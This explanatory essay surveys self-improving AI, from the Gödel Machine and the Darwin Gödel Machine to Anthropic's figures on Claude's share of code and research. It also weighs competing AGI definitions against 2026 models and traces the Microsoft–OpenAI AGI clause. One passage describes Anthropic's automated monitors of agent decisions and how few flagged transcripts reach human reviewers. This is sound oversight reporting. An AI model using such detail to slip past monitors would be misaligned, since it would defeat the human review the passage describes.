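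A system that edits itself can also make itself worse, and a worse system may be less able to notice the mistake. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a design that avoids this by changing itself only after proving that the change will help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. It works like this:

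1. The designer gives a computer two programs. One acts in the world using any ordinary method, such as learning from rewards. The other searches for proofs.
2. The designer also supplies axioms, which are statements that the proofs can take for granted. They describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment and the goal.
3. While the first program works, the second tries out many short programs that write proofs. Each attempt concerns one possible rewrite of the machine's software.
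4. The search succeeds when it finds a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected value than leaving the software alone.
5. The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the software, including the program that searches for proofs.

The goal is usually to maximise the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. If r(t) is the reward at time t and T is the end of the machine's life, the value u at time t is:

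u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

E means the expected value, or the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The statement that the machine has to prove is:

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current software)

Keeping the current software includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side accounts for better rewrites that the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110, but the machine can expect 125 if it waits for a better one. The inequality is false, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite that passes this test is the best choice available, given the axioms and the goal. If the axioms misdescribe the world, the rewrite may not be the best choice.

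### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some proofs would be easy. For example, if the machine could double the speed of its proof search with negligible overhead, it could prove that the change was worthwhile without calculating the exact reward, because it would only have to show which option was better.

Most useful changes can't be proved to help in advance, because their value depends on facts about the world. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Even this seemingly helpful tool could confuse an agent whose model is used to a different one. To prove that the tool would help, the designer would need axioms that describe how a model with billions of weights behaves on tasks it hasn't seen, and nobody has such a theory.

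Using probabilities doesn't fully solve this problem. Schmidhuber allows axioms about uncertainty, and the machine can use its own observations in a proof. So it could try a change, record the result and prove that the change will probably help in future. But the proof would need an axiom about how well past tests predict future performance, and choosing that axiom is the difficult part.

The search can also take too long. Schmidhuber's method divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, with less for longer ones. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions, and the right program is 20 instructions long and needs 20 steps to write its proof. If the search initially weights all instructions equally, that program gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. Finding the proof would take about 2 × 10²¹ steps, or over 60,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber proves that the method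 is optimal in a sense that ignores constant factors like this one. Modern AI could search much more efficiently, but it would still need the right axioms.

Finally, Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some changes that would help. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". That underrates testing, because engineers adopt improvements that worked in trials, usually without proving anything.

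### Four kinds of self-change

"Self-improving" describes many kinds of programs. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed them and tried to define the recursive kind, in which improvements lead to further improvements. For current AI, a useful question is which part of the system changes.

| Kind of self-change | What changes | Example | Does the system rewrite its own code? |
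|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a task | The information the model is working with | An agent notes which key opens a door in a game | No |
| Updating its own weights | The numbers that store the model's skills | A model trains on the best of its own answers | No, if "code" means program instructions |
| Editing the software around the model | The harness | A coding agent writes itself a better search tool | Yes |
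| Designing a successor | A separate, new system | A model plans and runs the training of the next model | No, although it may write the new system's code |

The phrase "rewriting its own code" suits older AI programs, whose intelligence came from rules written by programmers. The program that runs a language model can be under a thousand lines long, while the model's skills are stored in billions of weights. Rewriting the program might make the AI faster without adding to its knowledge, whereas further training could transform its abilities by changing the weights and leaving the program as it is.

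Read literally, "rewriting its own code" covers only edits to the software. A looser reading could include changes to the weights, but that makes the requirement much like continual learning, which people want for a different reason. Designing a successor is harder to classify. If a model trains a better model and the company that owns them switches the old one off, the old model never improved, but the company would probably still consider the result an improvement because it now has a better system.

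### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small harness written in the programming language Python. The agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then goes through the following cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have produced few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
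2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

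Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can solve problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot tests whether they can write solutions in several programming languages. The table compares the starting agent with the best one the system found.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
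| SWE-bench, after replacing the model with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, after replacing the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best agents could view selected lines of a file and replace small pieces of text, whereas the first agent had to handle whole files. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best attempt. These changes also helped models other than the original one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the simple harness but much better with the improved one.

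The Polyglot result shows that an agent chosen for its test score may do worse on a wider set of tasks. The best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. An agent can come first partly by luck or because it suits those particular tasks. The SWE-bench score of 50 percent also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high.

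Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-modification mattered by running a version in which the original agent made every change. Its results improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests the better agents were also better at making improvements. Another version kept only the latest working agent and did worse because one bad change could hold back everything that followed. The full archive allowed the system to return to older agents. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents.

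The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but only the harness, the code around the language model. The model's weights never changed, and the agents couldn't alter the benchmarks, the archive or the way the system picked parents. Zhang and colleagues imagine future agents that rewrite their own training programs, but left this out because training a model requires so much computing power. Even without that training, one SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

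Later systems have loosened some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. An agent that scores 35 percent but whose descendants average 55 percent would be a better parent than one that scores 45 percent but whose descendants average 40 percent. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while working on a task.

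Hyperagents, a 2026 system, goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications, so the system can improve how it improves (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). But editing that procedure is still different from training a more capable model, as AI companies do when they build a successor.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase. 金融界, a Chinese financial news site, attributes the figure to a filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The share was over 80 percent in May, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, and less than 5 percent before the first release of the coding tool Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

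The September figure measures who wrote the code, not who decided what to build or whether the code was any good. It also isn't limited to the code that makes Claude work, since a company's codebase can include billing systems, websites and internal tools. The title of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "90 percent of Claude's code is now written by Claude", suggests a narrower scope.

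A high share doesn't show that people are writing less code. 金融界 reports that the same filing put the amount of code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 average. If an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, of which Claude writes 92 percent, the other 360 lines are more than the engineer's old total. Also, 45 times as much code isn't necessarily 45 times as useful, since AI can write long programs where short ones would do.

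The second figure relates more closely to self-improvement. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role from 0 to 5.

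At level 4, AI does most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise, which seems to be what "led" means. At level 5, it works with no human involvement, and Claude did none of the work at that level. But over 90 percent of the work was at least collaborative, which may help explain the rapid rise since February. If many tasks were just below the threshold for being led by AI, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it.

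The 26 percent figure has the same weakness as other shares of tasks, because it depends on how Anthropic divided and weighted the work. Claude's grades may also be consistently too generous or too harsh. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like these.

The figure also doesn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the remaining work, or smaller, because Claude's part takes time and people have to check it.

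Claude can work "under human supervision" while people see very little of its work, because the phrase describes who is in charge. IT之家 reports that Anthropic examined over a billion decisions by AI agents in August and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

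### Whether AGI has to improve itself

Interest in self-improvement has grown enough that it sometimes seems to be replacing AGI as the goal, though that doesn't make it a good definition of AGI. After OpenAI published two pieces about recursive self-improvement in 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he thought it was "their new AGI".

People can't inspect their own neurons and install a better method of reasoning. If people are generally intelligent, then general intelligence doesn't require self-improvement in this strict sense.

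People arguably improve themselves too, since practice changes the connections in their brains and they use notebooks, calculators and other aids. If this is enough, the requirement is only that AGI can learn and use tools, which many definitions already include. A stricter requirement that people can't meet would add something new, but it would exclude people, the usual example of general intelligence. Anyone who thinks people are too specialised to be the example can reject this argument, but still has to explain why generality requires a system to edit itself.

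If a definition did require self-improvement, it should require only the ability, as with autonomy, because an owner might forbid a capable system to change its own files.

Self-improvement isn't sufficient either. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, can compile its own source code. If programmers add a new method for making programs faster, the compiler can apply it to itself and produce a faster compiler. It has then rewritten its own code, but it still can only compile. The Darwin Gödel Machine is much more flexible, yet Zhang and colleagues tested its improvements only on coding. A system could become extremely good at improving its own code without getting better at unrelated tasks, such as planning a holiday.

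The best argument for linking self-improvement to AGI is that it follows from breadth:

1. AGI can do any cognitive work that people can do.
2. AI research is cognitive work that people can do.
3. So AGI can do AI research, including research that would improve a system like itself.

The argument is valid, but many definitions of AGI don't support its first premise. The table shows what happens under several of them.

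| Standard for AGI | Does it include the ability to do AI research? |
|---|---|
| Legg: what people can typically do | No, since a typical person can't do it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's abilities | No, since specialist know-how is left out |
| Morris and colleagues' Competent level: the median skilled adult on most tasks | Probably, but AI research could be an exception |
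| METR: the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level | Very probably, for the same reason |
| Experts' standard in every field | Yes |

Even the last standard doesn't guarantee much self-improvement. An AI that equals the best researchers still needs computers to run experiments and train models. J. Storrs Hall also points out that being able to build an equal doesn't imply being able to improve without limit. If people can build an AI as intelligent as a person, that AI could presumably build another at the same level, but neither could necessarily build a better one.

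People who expect AGI to improve itself may well be right, particularly if they mean an expert-level system, which is a reason to treat self-improvement as a probable consequence of AGI. Requiring it would change little in an expert-level definition, but would turn the modest standard of a definition based on ordinary adults into a very demanding one.

### Why Recursive AI has its own name

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a separate category, Recursive AI, for AI that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and create markedly more advanced AI systems without human input. They list it alongside AGI as one of several kinds of strategically important AI, some of which could arrive before or after AGI.

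Recursive AI could come before AGI because AI research doesn't use every human ability. A system might be brilliant at designing experiments, writing training programs and interpreting the results but fall short of 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI test because it can't follow a film or keep a beat. AGI could also come first, because a system with the abilities of a well-educated adult might, like most graduates, know too little about AI research to build a better model.

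The definition also says "entire," so a system that did 99 percent of the work but relied on people to choose the final training run wouldn't be Recursive AI. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work in its August assessment, so Claude didn't meet the definition then, no matter how much of the code it wrote.

Hendrycks and colleagues give Recursive AI its own name because a system that no longer needs human researchers could progress much faster, perhaps leading to superintelligence. An ordinary AGI might have large effects by doing other people's jobs without ever starting this process.

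Separate names also make forecasts clearer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That is close to a forecast of Recursive AI, and it could come true before any system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

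## What each definition says about the systems of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He left users to decide whether the model was AGI, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, "AGI has arrived."

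Neither man gave a definition or a threshold. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected a single big moment but now thinks AGI came in bits and pieces. He suggested that the AGI era could start with computer use, Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does.

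Brockman was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which took place before the announcement. He said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a claim about people's thresholds, which a survey could measure.

In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang didn't mention this definition in September. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it. Those two tests are very different, because a talented founder using a model could supply most of the judgment.

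### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society responded by collecting the tests of general intelligence researchers had proposed over the decades and looking for public results from Astra on each. The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the coffee test and Morris and colleagues' levels. The table shows some of the scores it gathered, apart from those on ARC-AGI-3.

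| Test | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions on many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating office workflows | 41.4% |

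A percentage score depends on how hard the questions are, and these figures don't include people's scores on the same tests, so they don't show whether Astra is brilliant at mathematics or poor at office work by human standards. Astra would be better than skilled office workers if they scored 30 percent on AutomationBench, and much worse if they scored 90. The scores therefore aren't enough to place Astra in Morris and colleagues' matrix, which uses human percentiles.

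Some of the classic tests had no results for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The missing result matters little for the imitation game, because researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, much more often than they identified the real humans as human.

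A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers can't explain through its design. Language models may pass too easily, because their designers can't fully explain even routine answers. The coffee test is too hard for Astra, which has no body to make coffee with.

The AGI Society also distinguishes what Astra can do from what OpenAI's models can do together. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is strong evidence about OpenAI's technology but weaker evidence about Astra, the model Huang and Brockman were discussing.

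The distinction matters less under OpenAI's charter, whose plural "systems" could cover both models, than under a definition that requires one general system.

### The argument in *Nature*

Long before Astra, some researchers had declared that AGI was here. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based the claim on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess or compose music. But Agüera y Arcas argues that language and reasoning aren't cleanly separated in language models.

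Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, made a more detailed case in *Nature* in February. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them.
2. Individual humans are the clearest examples of general intelligence, so it can't require anything that individual humans lack.
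3. We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. Today's language models supply more of this evidence than we demand of any individual person.
5. So today's language models are generally intelligent.

The second premise rules out several common demands. A machine doesn't have to be free of errors, a master of every field, or superintelligent, because no person is. The third premise means that a machine doesn't have to work like a brain.

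Chen and colleagues also reject the need for a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They reject the need for autonomy too, because they would call an oracle like the one at Delphi intelligent if it answered every question accurately but never did anything unprompted.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson sets out in an article for the University of California:

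| Tier | What it takes | Met by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, and general intelligence doesn't require it |

The evidence for the expert tier has become much stronger since February. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. Astra could search the literature and write scripts, but had no hints from people. It answered 98 percent correctly, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. The problems were unpublished, so it couldn't have memorised the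 solutions.

The superhuman tier no longer looks out of reach either, since few people ever achieve a breakthrough like a proof that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Breakthroughs in other sciences, though, may need experiments as well as reasoning. The weakest part of the expert tier is now "competent practical reasoning", which is harder to score than physics.

### Replies from philosophers

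In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. He gave the example of a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible typed conversation. Such a table, which might have to be larger than the visible universe, could do any task that a tester can set through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

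He also denied that it is biased to treat machines differently. In a grocery, you can tell at a glance that something is a fruit. If you knew that many people had been making convincing imitation fruit, you would need to look more closely. Likewise, it is reasonable to consider how a machine produced its answers.

Maudlin's example of a look-up table shows that intelligence can't be defined by behaviour, but not that language models resemble the table. Astra's answers to unpublished physics problems, for instance, can't have come from a store of replies to those problems. The example also matters little to definitions of AGI that concern only results, since a look-up table that could do every job would transform the economy whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

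Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the commentary: Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require a body. If controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, a disembodied alien might be intelligent without being AGI by that definition. Like Morris and colleagues, Chen and colleagues could limit their definition to tasks that need no physical action. But they would then be excluding the body by choice, and couldn't accuse people who include it of bias.

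Will Conner thought the example of the Oracle of Delphi was too quick a way to settle whether general intelligence requires autonomy. He wrote that a generally intelligent system plausibly must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle is a good example of intelligence without autonomy, but Conner's objection concerns *general* intelligence. An oracle could tell a hotel receptionist what to do about a guest with chest pains, but only if she thought to ask.

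Chen and colleagues reply to complaints about the amount of training data by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. Elisa Freschi objected that language models need so much more data than children that they seem to learn by a different process, with the child recognising patterns and the model relying on quantity. The chess comparison is convincing for skills a system already has, but less so for new tasks, because the slower learner would be the worse player for nine years.

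Another commenter argued that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions lie outside her expertise, so other people know when to check her answers, whereas a model's errors are harder to predict. This difference undermines the commentary's defence that people also have false memories and biases, because a colleague who warns you about her weak subjects is more useful than one who makes as many mistakes without warning.

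*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the commentary, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. That fits the uneven performance of current models, but we can still choose one sense and check whether a system meets it.

### The creative spark and the ten tasks

Goertzel has a different doubt about Astra. He told Musser that it lacks a creative spark, which is hard to test because he doesn't say what would count as one. Astra wrote its own Python libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. That is inventive by the standards of most programmers, though perhaps not the originality Goertzel has in mind. A definition based on typical adults wouldn't require more than this, but one based on the best scientists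 and artists might.

At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage turned their disagreement into a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the money alone, Brundage needs a ten-in-eleven chance of winning, or about 91 percent, to break even on average.

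The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, which most people can do, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which hardly anyone can do. They vary this much because the list combines Marcus's criteria for AGI with his criteria for AI that equals leading humans. The AGI Society notes that Marcus and Brundage treat eight successes as strong evidence of generality. However, a machine could be as capable as an ordinary adult and still fail several of the tasks.

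On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A brief online summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, reports that he credited Astra with one or two a few days later. The video game is plausibly one of them, given how quickly Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3, though commercial games are much larger. Two would still be six short of the threshold.

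Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of moving the threshold for AGI towards superintelligence. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition in 2025, then cited the ten tasks in reply to Huang. But the tasks come from an earlier bet, so he didn't invent them to exclude Astra. The better criticism is that he has endorsed two standards that could lead to different conclusions about the same system.

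Forrester says AGI has arrived but is "barely competent". Its criteria are learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. To its credit, it published them in August 2025, before Astra existed. But at the first of its four stages, a system has to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, and such a system is close to what other people call narrow AI.

### A table of verdicts

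Most of the detailed evidence is about the September version of Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are newer, and all three scored above 97 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with memory supplied by their developers. The table includes the best result from any of these systems and the mathematical proofs of 2026. "Undecidable" means that the published evidence can't settle the matter, though future evidence might.

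| Definition | Requirement | Best current evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level | Language models have handled such a range since 2023 | Met |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth like an individual human's | Expert results in mathematics, physics and other fields | Met |
| Moving fluidly between tasks | Switching about as well as a person does | Demonstrations, but no comparison with people | Undecidable |
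| Shanahan | Learning as broad a range of tasks as a human | Near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games, with little evidence beyond games | Undecidable |
| ARC Prize | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human | Fewer actions than people in most games, with most other skills untested | Undecidable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for ten abilities | No published score for these models | Undecidable |
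| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | The median skilled adult's standard on most non-physical tasks | High scores in many fields, but few human percentiles | Undecidable |
| Legg | Every cognitive thing that people can typically do | Models still don't adapt to a colleague over months | Not met |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Reliability falls sharply on longer jobs | Not met |
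| METR | Expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work | The same, and the work includes projects that take months | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten tasks | Two at most | Not met |
| Recursive AI | The whole of AI research and development without human input | No fully autonomous work in Anthropic's August assessment | Not met |
| Exceeding humans at everything | Better than the best person at every cognitive task | People are still better at running long projects | Not met |

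Legg's definition allows no failures, so a single one is enough to disqualify a system. Forrester reports that what Astra learns in a session disappears when the session ends, and that today's models don't build up shared context as a colleague does. Brockman would reply that it doesn't matter whether memory is in a model's weights or on a scratchpad, and that scratchpads have worked far better than anyone expected. If someone shows that a system with a scratchpad can learn a job over several months as an ordinary person does, critics will have to find a different failure to argue that it doesn't meet Legg's definition.

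The evidence against the charter's and METR's definitions is mostly about reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call Astra AGI, reports that the model could work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. Few employers would accept a bookkeeper who got half the accounts wrong, so the shorter time is a better guide to which jobs Astra could take over.

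Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved time off too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. This only illustrates how small misjudgments can add up over a long job, since the shop opened before Astra's release and many human shopkeepers lose money too.

There is thin but suggestive evidence that the systems of 2026 can move fluidly between tasks. Axios describes a video in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while looking for food and booking a tennis court. However, OpenAI chose what to show, and nobody gave a person the same mix of tasks. The card-sorting and tool-switching experiments that would allow a comparison with people used older models.

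The undecided verdicts have different causes. Giving the new models Hendrycks and colleagues' test could settle fairly soon whether they meet that definition. More testing wouldn't fully settle whether they meet Shanahan's definition, because it doesn't specify how well or how quickly the machine must learn.

Todd was firmer in early 2026, judging that the models of the time failed all four of the definitions he considered most prominent, including Morris and colleagues' and the charter's. His reasons included that they often failed at simple web navigation and played Pokémon worse than children. Astra's computer use and the ARC-AGI-3 results have weakened both of these reasons. His point about projects that last more than a couple of days has held up better.

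The systems of 2026 clearly meet only two of the 13 definitions in the table, which gives little support to Brockman's prediction about "most people's AGI threshold." But researchers and companies wrote most of these definitions, and the public may have much lower thresholds.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Two people could agree on how a system performs on every task either of them can think of and still argue over whether it is AGI. They would then be disagreeing about what the term means, or what they want it to refer to. If agreeing on the results would end the argument, they disagree about facts.

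Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute in Sydney, disagrees on the facts with anyone who thinks Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he is confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Giving the same puzzles to Astra and a group of eight-year-olds could prove him right. Marcus and Brundage's bet is also factual, because they agreed on the tasks and judges in advance.

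Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* includes the complaint that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. This is also a factual claim, and testers could check it by rewriting the prompts and seeing how far the scores fall.

Forrester and Marcus mainly disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means. Both accept that Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 and that it has completed few, if any, of the ten tasks. Agüera y Arcas and METR would probably also agree about most of what Astra can do.

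More tests also wouldn't settle Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues, since he would accept every result and still ask what had produced it. That question matters for deciding whether a machine understands anything, though someone deciding whether to hire a bookkeeper can ignore it.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI, because there is no sufficiently stable definition to judge it by. But without one, it is as hard to show that Astra isn't AGI as to show that it is. Either claim becomes testable once the speaker chooses a definition.

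People would stop arguing about whether AGI has arrived only if they agreed on what counts as AGI. LeCun and Hassabis disagree even about whether people have general intelligence, and no new fact about people seems likely to settle that disagreement. Huxiu therefore makes a similar mistake when it argues that the continuing dispute proves AGI hasn't arrived.

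## What the choice of definition changes in contracts and safety work

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", which left AGI itself outside the deal (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

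OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had "attained AGI", according to VentureBeat. The board's standard, taken from the company's charter, was outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms wouldn't cover any system that met that standard.

*AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes the clause as a safeguard against commercial exploitation or abuse of powerful new AI. The clause also gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. OpenAI gained from a low threshold because its board could declare AGI to get out of the contract, or use that possibility to bargain for better terms. A high threshold would benefit Microsoft by extending its access. The charter's wording could support either threshold, since an honest board could measure "most" work by jobs or by wages and get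 different answers.

### The $100 billion profit test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this test supplemented the charter's standard.

Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A profit test could also miss machines that are general. If five companies built machines that could do almost any job, competition might keep prices so low that none of them made much money. Whether a machine passed could therefore depend on how many companies sold similar ones.

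The test makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so Microsoft would keep its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay investors everything they were owed. The test also put AGI years away, because OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $20 billion a year, it would reach that amount at the end of 2033.

However, the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have claimed AGI earlier on the basis of a forecast, and Microsoft could have responded with a lower forecast. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from an early declaration than it would have under the original clause alone.

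### From an expert panel to fixed dates

By 2025 the clause was causing conflict. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was considering an antitrust suit if it couldn't get a new contract, according to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*. The title quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on companies that declare their own AGI milestones. Nadella also proposed that true AGI means 10 percent economic growth, a definition METR lists. He may well have believed this, but such a high threshold also suited his company.

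In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they made less of their contract depend on one (Microsoft, 2025). In April 2026, they replaced the remaining AGI conditions with dates and a cap on payments (Microsoft, 2026).

| | Original clause | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Nobody has to |
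| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Lasts through 2032 and includes AGI, but is exclusive only until AGI | Lasts through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Exclude AGI | Last until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Terms exclude AGI | Last until the panel verifies AGI | Last through 2030, up to a cap |
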